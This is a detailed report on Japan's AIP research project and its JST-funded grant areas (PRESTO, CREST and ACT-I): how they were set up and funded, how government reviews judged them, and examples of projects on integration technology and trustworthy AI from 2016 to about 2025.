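# JST's PRESTO Programme within Japan's AIP Project

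## How the AIP Project was set up in 2016

In fiscal 2016, Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) launched the Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform Project (AIP Project), a ten-year programme of research on artificial intelligence, big data, the internet of things (sensors and machines that exchange data over networks) and cybersecurity. It was planned to run from April 2016 to March 2026 (fiscal 2016 to 2025). RIKEN, a national research institute, built a new AI centre for the project, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funding body, contributed a network of research grants. Some of these came from PRESTO (Sakigake in Japanese), JST's programme of grants for individual scientists.

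The AIP Project contains both a RIKEN centre and a JST network, whose names are easy to confuse. The centre is the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, or RIKEN AIP, which ministry papers often call simply the AIP Center. The network is the AIP Network Laboratory, which consists of grants that JST placed under one director and has no building of its own. On its page *AIP Network Lab*, JST lists four grant programmes as part of the laboratory: PRESTO, CREST, ACT-I and the later ACT-X. The distinction between project, centre and network matters most for budgets, because a figure with "AIP" in its label may cover the whole project or only RIKEN's part.

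### From a ministry's objective to a researcher's grant

JST's research themes must fit a strategic objective, a broad research goal set by MEXT. Under each objective, JST opens one or more research areas, each a themed group of grants with its own calls for proposals, advisers and regular meetings. A research supervisor, usually a senior academic or industrial researcher, runs the area and leads the choice of projects. JST (2016) described this process for the AIP Project in a press presentation in June 2016. MEXT's objective that year concerned technology for using large and varied data with AI. JST opened three new research areas under it, one each in CREST, PRESTO and ACT-I, and accepted proposals from 1 June to 27 July.

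CREST funds teams, while PRESTO funds individuals. JST created ACT-I that year for people earlier in their careers who worked in informatics. Applicants had to be under 35, and JST hoped for proposals from graduate students and young company researchers. An ACT-I grant lasted one year and four months and was normally 3 million yen, with a maximum of 5 million. After a progress review, about a third of the projects could continue to a second phase of up to two years, with up to 10 million yen a year.

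PRESTO took fewer projects than ACT-I, the other programme for individuals. In the November 2016 issue of its magazine, JST (2016) said that a PRESTO area took about ten projects per call on average, while some thirty were planned for ACT-I. CREST grants normally ran for five and a half years, but JST split this period in two for the new CREST area on AI because the technology was moving fast and competition was fierce. Fairly small teams would start with two and a half years of funding. Those with results worth taking further would get three more years, provided they worked with companies or local governments or founded a start-up.

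Applicants to PRESTO had to meet five criteria, which JST presented at a briefing for the 2016 call. The proposal had to serve the strategic objective set by the ministry and fit the purpose of the research area. It had to be original, ambitious basic research with prospects of reaching a high international standard. The applicant had to be likely to help the whole area develop, partly through debate with other researchers. The idea had to be the applicant's own and suited in scale to one person, and the applicant needed to have some lead towards it already. None of the criteria required a proposal to contribute to RIKEN's centre or to the AIP Project as such.

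### The council and the two directors

Political direction came from above MEXT. On 12 April 2016 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced a Strategic Council for AI Technology, which was to draw up national research goals and a roadmap for industry within the fiscal year. It first met on 18 April. The Cabinet Office's *３省連携に関連した取組状況の概要説明*, a set of slides on cooperation between ministries, lists the council's members. Yuichiro Anzai, an AI researcher who headed the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, chaired it. The other members included the presidents of the universities of Tokyo and Osaka, two representatives of the business federation Keidanren, and the heads of five public agencies, including RIKEN and JST. JST calls the council a "control tower" over those five agencies, which answer to three ministries: MEXT, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and the Ministry of Internal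 Affairs and Communications.

Each ministry had its own AI centre. Masashi Sugiyama, the director of RIKEN AIP, described the division of labour in *理化学研究所革新知能統合研究センターの挑戦* (2017). The economy ministry's centre, at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), leaned towards industrial applications, the communications ministry's institute worked on language processing and brain research, and RIKEN AIP worked on mathematical foundations. The Strategic Council for AI Technology delivered its strategy and roadmap in March 2017, according to its *人工知能技術戦略実行計画* (2018), and brought the Cabinet Office and three more ministries into its secretariat that December.

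Sugiyama was 41 in 2016 and a professor of machine learning at the University of Tokyo. RIKEN's rules gave the director independent authority over the centre's budget, staff and management. Takeo Kanade, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist, joined as special adviser. In its *AIP* slides for a government review that spring, MEXT argued that Japan would struggle to overtake Western laboratories by following their approach and should find its own.

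Sugiyama's counterpart at JST was Setsuo Arikawa, a former president of Kyushu University, who was acting head of the AIP Network Laboratory in June 2016 and its head by November. While Sugiyama could hire people and direct their work, Arikawa had eight research areas, five of them older than the project, each with a supervisor who already led the choice of grants. JST said the network was meant to link the areas, from the selection of projects through to the research, and to exchange results and people with RIKEN.

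### Two routes for the money

MEXT funded RIKEN's centre through a subsidy. It funded JST's part of the project through JST's operating grant, the general sum the state gives the agency, and JST then commissioned research from universities and institutes. The JST figures are therefore estimates of how much of the operating grant went to the relevant research areas, whereas the RIKEN subsidy has its own budget line. MEXT's *AIPプロジェクトに関するCSTI中間評価に関するご報告と今後の対応について* (2022), a presentation to one of the ministry's committees, includes a diagram of both funding routes.

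The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the Cabinet Office body that reviews large research projects, has published two figures for the AIP Project's fiscal 2016 budget that appear to contradict each other. Its re-evaluation of the *AIP: Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform Project* (2016) gives 5.4 billion yen, while its mid-term review, *「AIP:人工知能/ビッグデータ/IoT/サイバーセキュリティ統合プロジェクト」の中間評価結果* (2022), gives 1.45 billion yen.

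The figures differ in scope. In its slides for the 2016 review, MEXT divided a total of 5.448 billion yen into 1.45 billion for RIKEN, 1.15 billion for new JST projects and 2.849 billion for related JST projects already under way. The 2022 figure equals the RIKEN amount, and CSTI reviewed only RIKEN AIP that year.

The breakdown also differs considerably from MEXT's first plan. In *AIP：人工知能/ビッグデータ/IoT/サイバーセキュリティ統合プロジェクト* (2015), the ministry had requested 10 billion yen, nine tenths of it for RIKEN. JST's tenth was to support a hundred projects by researchers opening up new fields.

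| Billion yen | Request for fiscal 2016 | Budget, fiscal 2016 | Budget, fiscal 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIKEN AIP (subsidy) | 9.0 | 1.45 | 3.25 |
| JST (estimated share of operating grant) | 1.0 | 4.00 | 7.46 |
| Whole AIP Project | 10.0 | 5.45 | 10.71 |

RIKEN's centre started with less than a sixth of the funding MEXT had requested for it, while JST's new projects received slightly more than requested. Over half of the headline total was for grants that JST had awarded before the project existed, so the new money came to 2.6 billion yen, about a quarter of what MEXT had sought. RIKEN's subsidy doubled to 2.95 billion yen in fiscal 2017 and then levelled off a little above 3 billion. The balance between the two parts barely changed afterwards, and JST still accounted for about 70 per cent of the total in fiscal 2022. In funding terms, the AIP Project was mainly a grant programme, although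 officials and reviewers wrote about it mainly as a research centre.

Even at 5.45 billion yen, the AIP Project made up more than half of the Japanese government's identifiable AI spending for fiscal 2016. Cabinet Office slides put that spending at around 10 billion yen, excluding the agencies' general operating grants, and US government spending at over 30 billion yen.

### CSTI's reviews of 2015 and 2016

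CSTI must examine any new research programme likely to cost the state about 30 billion yen or more in total. It delivered its opinion on the AIP Project on 18 December 2015, while the following year's budget was still being prepared. In its evaluation of the *AIP: Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform Project* (2015), CSTI agreed that the state should lead such work and that public money was justified. But it found "many" weaknesses in the proposal as a workable project, and said that the vision, goals, management and content all needed to be more specific. CSTI wanted targets for three, five and ten years ahead, a definition of the "integrated platform", and an account of what each of the three ministries would do. It also wanted industry involved from the start, because it distrusted the linear model in which basic research leads to applied research and then to products.

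The sanction was a second review before full spending began. CSTI also named several tasks that MEXT had to start without waiting for a director to be chosen, including defining the director's powers and bringing RIKEN AIP and AIST's AI centre together on one site.

When the reviewers met again in May 2016, MEXT reported progress on most of this. Sugiyama was director-designate, and Parliament had just passed a law that let RIKEN pay internationally competitive salaries. The ministry conceded less on the shared site, proposing to bring the centres together at management level and to set up liaison laboratories and offices. CSTI was not satisfied and in September again called for the centres to share a location, but they stayed separate.

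The review of 15 September 2016 was friendlier in tone. CSTI acknowledged that the centre now existed and had concrete targets, such as support for difficult surgery, inspection of ageing infrastructure and prediction of extreme weather. But the project still lacked an overall research strategy, and CSTI asked for one with separate short-, medium- and long-term themes and milestones. It wanted some results within six months to two or three years, so that industry could react to them, and a "grand challenge" too difficult for private firms. MEXT had talked of a separate Japanese route, and CSTI replied that if the project was to take a different approach from the West, it had to specify what the approach was and why it was better.

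During the 2015 review, MEXT distinguished three senses of "integration": combining AI modules through a common language, combining the tools for processing big data securely, and joining modules, databases and visualisation tools into a single platform. Nine months later, CSTI still found the meaning unclear. It asked what the four technologies would look like once integrated, and why they should be integrated at all.

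CSTI made four requests about the research. MEXT had promised technology that would go beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. CSTI wanted the project to establish scientifically what deep learning can and cannot do, so that any claim to have surpassed it could be judged. It also wanted specific research themes set soon for learning accurately from little data, because many of the social problems on MEXT's list offered few labelled examples. It asked the project to develop AI that can explain its outputs, because companies are responsible for the safety of their products. Finally, it asked the project to study the social and institutional conditions under which people would accept such systems.

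MEXT's slides that spring had already listed learning from sparse and incomplete data, accountability, fairness and the ethics of AI as possible research for RIKEN. On small data in particular, CSTI complained that MEXT had set a direction but not yet made a plan.

CSTI heard evidence from MEXT and RIKEN, and in 2016 also from the other two ministries, but did not name JST in either review report. By September JST's calls had been closed for seven weeks, so any influence the reviews had on PRESTO did not come through the rules for the 2016 competition.

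### How the ministry answered

MEXT's numerical goals date from the same month as the 2016 review. In *AIP：人工知能/ビッグデータ/IoT/サイバーセキュリティ統合プロジェクト（拡充）* (2016), the ministry pledged that by fiscal 2025 RIKEN AIP would develop three next-generation AI technologies, produce three innovative results through AI-assisted scientific discovery, and have its work used in ten fields. These were end-of-project targets and did not yet provide the staged strategy that CSTI wanted.

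On 21 October 2019, RIKEN AIP presented a roadmap to 2025 at the first meeting of a government steering committee on AI. In the 2022 review, CSTI recorded MEXT's replies to its early criticisms. MEXT used the roadmap to answer two of them, the demands for short-, medium- and long-term goals and for research targets with a path to industry. On the division of work between ministries, MEXT cited the national AI Strategy of 2019, which gave RIKEN AIP responsibility for theory and basic technology. On staffing, it reported 53 heads of laboratory and 110 full-time researchers by January 2020. In 2015 MEXT had expected about 280 people in all, including office staff.

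The roadmap probably did not settle the strategic question. Eight months after it was presented, the ministry's information committee recommended that RIKEN AIP continue, but asked it to build and clarify a new vision and strategy. By then, two reviewing bodies had made much the same complaint, five years apart.

The requests about research content were met more fully. By 2021 the government's AI strategy had made RIKEN AIP responsible for machine learning for fields without big data, a theory of deep learning, methods to overcome its limits, and "Trusted Quality AI", the official term for reliable, high-quality systems. These topics are close to CSTI's 2016 list, but CSTI's influence is hard to judge because international research was moving in the same direction and MEXT had planned some of this work from the start.

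The list of replies does not include "integration". In 2022, CSTI recorded that RIKEN AIP had concentrated on AI, while support for research on big data, the internet of things and cybersecurity came through JST's network. This looks more like dividing up the four technologies than integrating them, and it left much of the project's original breadth to JST's grant programmes.

In 2022, CSTI accepted that MEXT had followed up its criticisms but found it "somewhat unclear" whether the ministry had judged the centre objectively against each criterion. The indicators MEXT presented in May 2022 help explain the doubt. The ministry had planned zero next-generation AI technologies in every year up to fiscal 2020 and counted zero. It had planned two real-world trials based on the centre's research by fiscal 2020 and counted one, with a target of ten by fiscal 2025.

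## The research areas in the network and the PRESTO area opened in 2016

The five older areas among the AIP Network Laboratory's first eight came from two earlier strategic objectives, one set in 2013 on big data and the other in 2014 on creative collaboration between people and machines. These areas kept their supervisors and themes when they joined the network. Before then, researchers had built contacts within their own area, as JST explained in the July 2017 issue of its magazine.

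For new areas, JST added a sentence to the public description saying that the area would run as part of the AIP Project. It did this for the CREST area on AI opened in 2016. The same sentence appears in JST's *研究領域「IoT が拓く未来」研究領域事後評価用資料* (2025), the final report on a PRESTO area for the internet of things, and a similar one appears in JST's *AI powered Research Innovation / Creation*, the page of an ACT-X area. MEXT noted in 2022 that further areas might join if they had a close affinity with the project.

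The list below combines JST's June 2016 chart with MEXT's list for fiscal 2021. For areas older than the project, the year shown is that of their strategic objective. "By" before a year means the area was running that year but may have opened earlier.

| Start | Programme | Supervisor | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | CREST | Kitsuregawa | Core technology for integrating big data |
| 2013 | PRESTO | Kitsuregawa | Core technology for integrating big data |
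| 2013 | CREST | Tanaka | Big data applications in science and society |
| 2014 | CREST | Hagita | Human-machine collaboration |
| 2014 | PRESTO | Yasuura | Information technology in harmony with society |
| 2016 | CREST | Etoh | AI technology for innovation |
| 2016 | PRESTO | Kurohashi | Information technology for new social systems |
| 2016 | ACT-I | Goto | Information and the future |
| by 2019 | CREST | Mase | Interaction between people and information environments |
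| 2019 | PRESTO | Tokuda | Internet of things |
| 2020 | PRESTO | Arimura | Trustworthy AI |
| 2020 | CREST | Aizawa | Trustworthy AI systems |
| 2020 | ACT-X | Kuniyoshi | AI applied across academic fields |
| by 2021 | PRESTO | Rekimoto | People and the future of interaction |
| by 2021 | PRESTO | Sakaue | Mathematical structures and their uses |
| by 2021 | PRESTO | Higashino | Stronger information infrastructure for social change |
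| by 2021 | CREST | Ueda | Mathematics and information science for using data |
| by 2021 | CREST | Okabe | System software for a data-driven society |
| by 2021 | CREST | Okada | Data- and AI-driven life science |
| by 2021 | ACT-X | Kawarabayashi | Frontiers of mathematics and informatics |

By fiscal 2021 the network had doubled to sixteen areas, and Hagita's was the only one left from before 2016. JST had first used the network to regroup old grants, but by then it included most of JST's new work in informatics, including mathematics and life science. JST's *Technology, Application and Research Areas*, a directory with data up to October 2023, counts 696 researchers on 433 projects since April 2022. The directory also lists newer areas, such as one in PRESTO on human-centred interaction.

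### One objective, three research areas

MEXT developed the 2016 strategic objective through its usual procedure for finding promising research, analysing citation links between papers and then asking experts which trends deserved attention. The two that stood out were combining AI, big data and the internet of things into future social systems, and securing a society full of connected devices. After a workshop with academics and people from industry, MEXT wrote a single objective on "integration technology". Minoru Etoh, the supervisor of the new CREST area, included its full text in a mid-term report, *研究領域中間評価用資料* (2021).

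The objective had goals in data analysis, system control and security. For data analysis, researchers might combine medical scans with electronic records to find early signs of disease. For system control, a self-driving car might pick out the sensor data it needs for safety and discard the rest, or a city might turn its street cameras, phones and vehicles into an emergency network after an earthquake. The security goal covered lightweight encryption for small devices and ways to verify where data came from. MEXT also asked for links with research under the 2013 and 2014 objectives.

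Sadao Kurohashi, the supervisor of the PRESTO area, later defined integration technology as a total system that makes good use of its component technologies. His definition is clearer than anything CSTI had found in MEXT's plans when it complained about the term in September 2016. But a total system needs someone to put it together, and JST divided the objective among three programmes that funded different people on different terms.

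Etoh, then an executive at the mobile operator NTT Docomo, based the CREST area on the view that Japan's weakness in AI was implementation. Etoh thought small teams could not beat American and Chinese technology giants in direct competition, but could solve a well-chosen problem in fishing, medicine or driving. Applicants had to commit either to a social problem or to a general-purpose AI technology, and Etoh rejected proposals in between. In a final report, also titled *研究領域事後評価用資料* (2024), Etoh described favouring proposals that split the reviewers seven to three, as an investor might. The area encouraged scientific papers but gave them little weight.

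The area's 18 teams were chosen from 140 applications, and each received up to 75 million yen for the first of CREST's two phases. Etoh warned them that only about half would go on to the second, worth up to 300 million yen. JST funded 11 teams in that phase. Two of them had each been formed by merging two existing teams, which Etoh had advised against. A cancer-diagnosis team left after the first phase because companies could carry its endoscopy work forward, and it took its research on other cancers to a different government programme.

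Masataka Goto of AIST ran the ACT-I area, "Information and Future", which gave much smaller grants for ideas from anywhere in informatics. According to JST's *ACT-I Information and future*, the area served the objectives of 2013 and 2014 as well as 2016, so "integration" can hardly have narrowed the choice of topics. JST instead justified the programme by pointing to Japan's falling share of the world's papers on information and communications technology, and to the founders of Google and Facebook, who had started as students.

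### How Kurohashi chose the projects

The PRESTO area's full name was "Fundamental Information Technologies toward Innovative Social System Design". Kurohashi, a professor of informatics at Kyoto University, explained its reasoning in the area's final report to JST, *「新しい社会システムデザインに向けた情報基盤技術の創出」研究領域事後評価用資料* (2022). Kurohashi argued that integration technology would not appear all at once, so the area should train people who could advance their own technique and also see how it connected with neighbouring techniques and with society. "Social system design" was meant to give researchers from very different fields a common topic.

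Proposals had to make a technical contribution to information technology, but applicants also had to explain what future social system their work could serve and show that they could foresee the steps by which society would change. The call listed transport, health and nursing care, robotics, disaster prevention, and the automatic translation and organisation of text as possible fields, but applicants could propose others. Kurohashi had eleven advisers, three of them from companies. At least three advisers read each proposal, and Kurohashi made the final choice after interviews.

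| Call | Applications | Interviews | Grants | Women | Foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 112 | 30 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 | 66 | 27 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018 | 77 | 30 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 255 | 87 | 32 | 3 | 2 |

The overall success rate of 12.5 per cent was almost the same as in Etoh's CREST area. Successful applicants were 35 years old on average. Their grants totalled 1.185 billion yen, or about 37 million each for roughly three and a half years. The grants ranged from 7 million yen for a project on discrete mathematics to 55 million for one on robots that handle unfamiliar objects.

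To keep the topics from clustering, the area drew up a one-page chart that sorted projects by technical field and by whether they developed basic technology or applied it. Reviewers could see from it which combinations were missing. Kurohashi describes the chart in connection with the 2018 call, when the area added work on understanding physical spaces and on searching open data, along with more medical and care applications. By then it had awarded 21 of its 32 grants, so the chart can have made only small corrections to the mix. The earlier variety of topics came more from the broad call and the range of advisers.

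### How much of the portfolio was AI

Kurohashi divided the finished projects into 11 on interfaces with people, 15 on social systems and social problems, and 6 on the theory of AI, machine learning and mathematics. Counting only the last group would understate the amount of AI research, because many projects in the other two also relied on AI. Judging by titles and summaries, 19 of the 32 projects centred on machine learning or on established branches of AI such as language, speech and image processing. These included a spoken dialogue system, the automatic evaluation of machine translation, and software to help non-specialists diagnose epilepsy.

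Ten projects belong to wider information technology or robotics. One researcher built a child-like android with a more expressive face, another built a wearable device that supports movement, and a third built a video surveillance system that used about 80 per cent less power than earlier ones. Takuya Azumi developed a software platform for processors with many cores and showed that it could run a slow, fully automated car. The remaining three projects, on privacy-preserving data mining, recognition of human activity and search engines for open data, could fit either category.

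About three fifths of the portfolio was AI research, most of which applied or adapted AI methods. Only four projects were mainly about learning methods or how AI systems work. In one of these, Tomoyuki Kaneko of the University of Tokyo examined the internal states of programs that play shogi (Japanese chess), aiming to let people communicate with a reasoning AI.

AI appears to make up a smaller share of the later network as a whole. JST's directory profiles 591 researchers, who could each choose up to two technical categories per project. They chose "Computational and Artificial Intelligence" 224 times, so at most 38 per cent of them put their work in that category, although others in categories such as robotics or imaging may well use AI.

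The three-way split also covered the objective unevenly. Security was one of MEXT's three goals, yet Kurohashi's report places only one of the 32 projects under security and privacy, Hiromi Arai's project on analysing personal data without exposing it. Three of the CREST area's 18 teams worked on security. JST gave the subject more room in 2019, when security was one of the two goals of Tokuda's area. Seven of Kurohashi's researchers worked on speech or text, whereas Etoh regretted receiving no applications on basic speech and language technology. Individual grants thus supported a field that the larger team grants missed, shortly before language models became central to AI.

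### Three projects

Tomoki Toda of Nagoya University worked on voice conversion, in which a computer changes the sound of a voice while keeping the words. Existing systems learned statistically how to map one voice to another and left the speaker passive. Toda's systems let the speaker adjust in response to the output, so person and machine adapted to each other. The most direct use could be to help people who have lost their larynx speak or sing with a better voice. Toda built demonstration systems and went on to lead a CREST team in Mase's area.

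Yasuko Matsubara, who moved from Kumamoto University to Osaka University during the grant, developed methods to forecast events from the streams of data that sensors and websites produce. Her programs fit nonlinear models to the data as it arrives, identify the factors behind a change and predict events such as a machine failure in a factory. The work led to nine patent applications and long-term collaborations with large Japanese companies. Matsubara had two children during the grant. JST paused and extended the project each time, so she finished with the researchers chosen a year after her.

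Masaaki Imaizumi, then at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, studied why deep learning works so well. He analysed the generalisation error, which is the error a trained model makes on data it has not seen. In theory, this error should fall very slowly as the training data grow if each example contains many numbers, as an image does. Such data often vary in only a few underlying ways, and Imaizumi proved that deep networks can exploit this to reduce their error faster. He obtained a second result for networks whose output stays the same under certain changes to the input, such as reordering the points in a three-dimensional scan. According to Kurohashi's report, the error falls exponentially with the degree of this invariance. Imaizumi also developed a learning algorithm that uses the theory to design networks.

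In 2016, CSTI asked the AIP Project to establish scientifically what deep learning can and cannot do. Imaizumi's project comes closest to that request, but it came through an open call about social systems, and Kurohashi's account does not connect the two.

### Results and the evaluators' verdict

The area reported 295 papers, 86 awards and 32 patents. Twenty of the 32 researchers were promoted during their grants, five of them to full professor. Several, including Toda, returned to the network for their next grant. Yuichi Tanaka joined Tokuda's PRESTO area and Azumi joined Higashino's.

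The report by JST's external evaluators, *研究領域事後評価報告書*, was favourable on nearly every point. The evaluators judged the selection policy, advisers and management appropriate, praised the flexible treatment of Matsubara, and concluded that the area had contributed sufficiently to the strategic objective. They also noted that the theory group, the smallest of the three, had written more than 30 per cent of the area's 235 international papers. That is about twelve papers per theorist, compared with six per researcher in the other groups, though papers are a poor measure of projects that produced software or a robot.

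Some of this praise is hardly independent, because the evaluators' summaries of the interface and social-systems groups repeat Kurohashi's own sentences almost word for word. They include his claim that researchers had already begun to put new social systems into practice. The evidence for that claim is released software, joint research with companies, a consortium and trials, including a reading-support test with several thousand schoolchildren. These are solid results for individual researchers but do not yet amount to social systems.

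The claim about integration is even weaker. Kurohashi argued that because each researcher had worked and cooperated towards a social system of their own, the area as a whole had achieved the total system the objective called for. The evaluators reported this argument as the area's "story" without testing it. No project combined the others' technologies into one system, and it would have been surprising if one had, given that the area consisted of 32 individual grants. The area's stated aim of training people and building a network among them fits the results better.

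The *研究領域事後評価報告書* for Yasuura's older PRESTO area is more demanding on this point. It rates the area excellent overall but finds the researchers' scenarios for social acceptance still insufficient and notes a lack of results from interaction between projects. Neither evaluation mentions the AIP Project, so neither panel appears to have judged its area by its contribution to that project.

Kurohashi was franker than the evaluators about the theme's limits. He wrote that the pandemic had shown that many social problems come more from customs, laws and attitudes than from technology. His advisers had come almost entirely from information science and engineering, and he called for funding schemes that would strongly support joint work with the humanities and social sciences.

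The evaluators suggested that the area publish the useful discussions from its results meetings. They also found the diversity of its researchers in gender, region and nationality "not sufficient", although they saw signs of effort. Of the 32 researchers, only three were women and two were foreign nationals, with one person belonging to both groups. The evaluators had judged diversity fully adequate in Yasuura's area, which had 30 researchers. The shortage continued in Tokuda's area, the next PRESTO area on a related subject, which chose 28 researchers between 2019 and 2021, including two women and two foreign nationals.

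## The 2020 PRESTO area on trustworthy AI and its CREST counterpart

In 2020 MEXT set a strategic objective called "Trusted AI", and JST opened two research areas under it. Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University supervised the PRESTO area, and Akiko Aizawa of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) the CREST area. The objective concerned the faults of AI itself, while the 2016 objective had concerned combining AI with other technologies.

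MEXT explained the objective's origin in a short statement, *Trusted AI*. In March 2019 the government's Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council adopted the "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI". In June it adopted the AI Strategy 2019, which stressed "Trusted Quality AI" as a way to bring AI into wider use.

MEXT saw several obstacles. Deep learning needs large amounts of labelled data, its results can be unfair or hard to explain, and it can fail in unfamiliar cases. The data may also be fake or falsified. The ministry set three targets:

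- new technologies that overcome the limits of current AI
- technologies that make AI systems reliable and safe
- technologies that make data reliable and help people take decisions and reach consensus

Much of this resembles CSTI's 2016 requests, especially those on the limits of deep learning, on small data and on explanation. But MEXT named only the 2019 documents as its basis.

### The PRESTO call

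JST ran Arimura's area from fiscal 2020 to 2025 as part of the AIP Project, according to the area's entry in its project database, *信頼されるAIの基盤技術* (2021). The area had five themes:

1. mathematical, computational and analytical techniques to overcome the weaknesses of current AI
2. precise definitions of new tasks for AI in society, with requirements such as robustness, transparency and fairness, and new ways to build systems that meet them
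3. guarantees of trustworthiness, safety and privacy for the data and information infrastructure behind AI
4. extension of AI to more kinds of data and tasks
5. methods for designing, developing and operating AI systems

The fourth theme made the area much wider than its name, since a researcher could qualify by taking AI into a new field.

JST gave examples of research under each of MEXT's targets in its 2021 call for proposals, *信頼される AI の基盤技術*. Researchers might combine deep learning with symbolic reasoning, look for causes rather than correlations, protect systems against malicious attacks, or design fair procedures for decisions with many participants. JST favoured work "by design", in which engineers build in a property such as privacy from the start. Applicants had to explain in their own words what was wrong with current AI, how they hoped to solve it and what new concept or method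 they wanted to create. JST did not want extensions of existing work, and told applicants not to fear failure.

A PRESTO project could receive up to 40 million yen, excluding overheads, over at most three and a half years. JST's English version of the call, *The fundamental technologies for Trustworthy AI*, instead lists the CREST area's terms of 300 million yen and up to five and a half years from fiscal 2020. Arimura (2022) confirmed the lower figures in slides for applicants, *さきがけ「信頼されるAIの基盤技術」研究総括説明*. Arimura planned about ten grants a year for three years, and JST awarded 11 in 2020 and 9 in 2021.

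The slides also show how Arimura thought about choosing projects. He described AI as a field in explosive change, and said that such a field needs broad support for many divergent ideas at first, before exchange and natural selection reduce their number. The first 20 projects fit that view. They include research on school tests, chemistry, animal movement and musical transcription, and some are only loosely linked to trust. JST later put only two of the 11 projects from 2020 under the heading of safety and robustness.

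### What the researchers did

JST evaluated those 11 projects in December 2023 and published the results in *研究領域「信頼されるAIの基盤技術」事後評価（課題評価）結果*. All the evaluations were favourable, but the only evaluators were Arimura and the area's 15 advisers, who had guided the projects. The technical results described in the evaluations are more useful than the praise.

Taisuke Kobayashi of NII worked on reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He was concerned with robustness, the ability to cope with disturbances up to the worst case, and safety, the ability to stay within set constraints, such as never hitting a person. Improving one can worsen the other. NII gives the example of a robot that hands an object to someone. If the robot's controller puts too much weight on the worst case, it may wrongly calculate that every movement risks a collision,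 and the handover fails.

Kobayashi planned to put safety first and then seek as much robustness as the task allowed. His robots use a learned model to predict the results of their actions, and he developed a training method that takes worst-case predictions into account. A controller then compares candidate sequences of actions, avoids those that fail and quickly chooses one that is safe, if not perfect. To save time, Kobayashi also compressed the robot's many measurements into a small set of variables. The controller ran without a graphics processor, and in tests a robot arm grasped objects that had not appeared in its training. JST's evaluators noted that he had developed components for individual tasks and asked him to extend the approach to general-purpose robots.

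Masaaki Nishino of the telecommunications company NTT observed that people can often list in advance the errors a system must not make. He added a verifier, a separate program that checks a machine-learning model's outputs against a specification. Nishino proved that, for any specification, the verifier does not raise the upper bound on the model's generalisation error. He also proved that adding the verifier only after training loses nothing if the model already predicts well enough. The method could keep generated text consistent with known facts or stop an automated vehicle from taking a dangerous action. It offers no protection against errors missing from the specification.

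Satoshi Hara of Osaka University wanted users to be able to question a model and then correct it. To provide explanations, he needed a measure of how relevant one example is to another within the model, and he found that comparing their gradients works well. An example's gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better, so two examples count as related if they would push the parameters in the same direction. Retraining a model to remove one fault can disturb the rest of it, so Hara also developed a method that keeps decision trees, which make predictions through a series of simple tests, more stable during retraining.

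Ayumi Igarashi, now at the University of Tokyo, studied how to fairly divide things that cannot be split, such as chores or medical supplies. For one class of these problems, she designed a procedure that is approximately fair, efficient and not open to manipulation by people who misstate their preferences, a combination that had been hard to achieve in earlier theoretical work. She also worked with a non-profit organisation to develop an app that suggests how couples and flatmates might share housework. This is good work on MEXT's third target, but it concerns fairness between people more than the trustworthiness of AI.

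Masaki Waga of Kyoto University leads one of two projects from the 2022 call that are closer to engineering. He works on detecting faults such as unfairness while a system is running. Detecting unfairness usually requires comparing decisions, because it shows up when similar cases end differently. *品質保証と説明の両立による信頼できる AIの構築技術* (Waga, 2024) describes a monitoring method that compares several places in a system's log and extracts the entries that together prove a violation. Waga also extended an algorithm that learns a simpler, state-by-state model of a system from its responses. This could help people understand AI systems that take numbers as input.

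Yoichi Tomioka of the University of Aizu worked on hardware faults. A failure in an AI system that runs infrastructure or medical equipment can kill people, but existing protection greatly increases chip area, power use and cost. Tomioka's project aimed to develop AI that detects a sudden fault and keeps recognising its inputs accurately enough, with little computation and a small chip. The project ran from October 2022 to March 2026, according to the University of Aizu's *持続可能な高効率AIの実現*.

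### Aizawa's twelve teams

The CREST area offered far more money to far fewer people. Aizawa (2025) gives the figures in a mid-term report, *研究領域「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料*.

| Call | Applications | Interviews | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41 | 12 | 5 |
| 2021 | 49 | 10 | 4 |
| 2022 | 38 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 128 | 31 | 12 |

The success rate was 9 per cent. The 12 teams' budgets total 3.729 billion yen, or about 311 million each on average, nearly eight times the PRESTO maximum. Etoh's CREST area had dropped teams halfway through, but Aizawa allocated the money over five years because she wanted stable projects. In exchange, teams had to commit to clear milestones to reach before their mid-term evaluation.

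JST (2021) told CREST applicants to choose a goal with high impact and work backwards from it, which is almost the reverse of the free exploration it asked for in PRESTO. Aizawa also required each team to define what it meant by trust and explain how it would measure that trust. She asked teams to consider including lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and future users, and two of her 12 advisers were specialists in the law or ethics of AI. Kurohashi had called for this kind of cooperation at the end of the 2016 PRESTO area.

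One of the larger grants funded Takayuki Ito's team at Kyoto University, which builds software agents that take part in online debates and help people reach agreement. The team ran four experiments in Indonesia and Afghanistan, with 20 to 200 participants each. Ethnic prejudice and anxiety between groups fell when the agents encouraged discussion and rose when they did not. Ito also founded a company, and local governments, schools and large firms now use its debate platform.

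### ChatGPT and the meaning of trust

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, shortly after JST had chosen the last teams. Aizawa had not expected generative AI to spread so fast. Its spread made her area's theme more urgent, but also meant that university teams were working alongside governments that were already writing rules and technology companies with enormous budgets. She asked every team to check its plan each year against the latest developments.

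The clearest change came in Kentaro Inui's team at Tohoku University, which had set out to build systems that explain their judgements in words. It added research on the inner workings of large language models, studying how a model stores facts about the world and whether the reasoning a prompt draws out matches the reasoning inside the model. Hisashi Kashima's team at Kyoto, which combines human labour with machine learning, began to treat language models as partners and to design data-analysis contests that use them.

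In JST's *CREST｢信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書*, the evaluators rated the CREST area excellent, praised its quick replanning and asked for more of it in the second half. They were less satisfied with cooperation between the teams, which they thought fell short of CREST's purpose.

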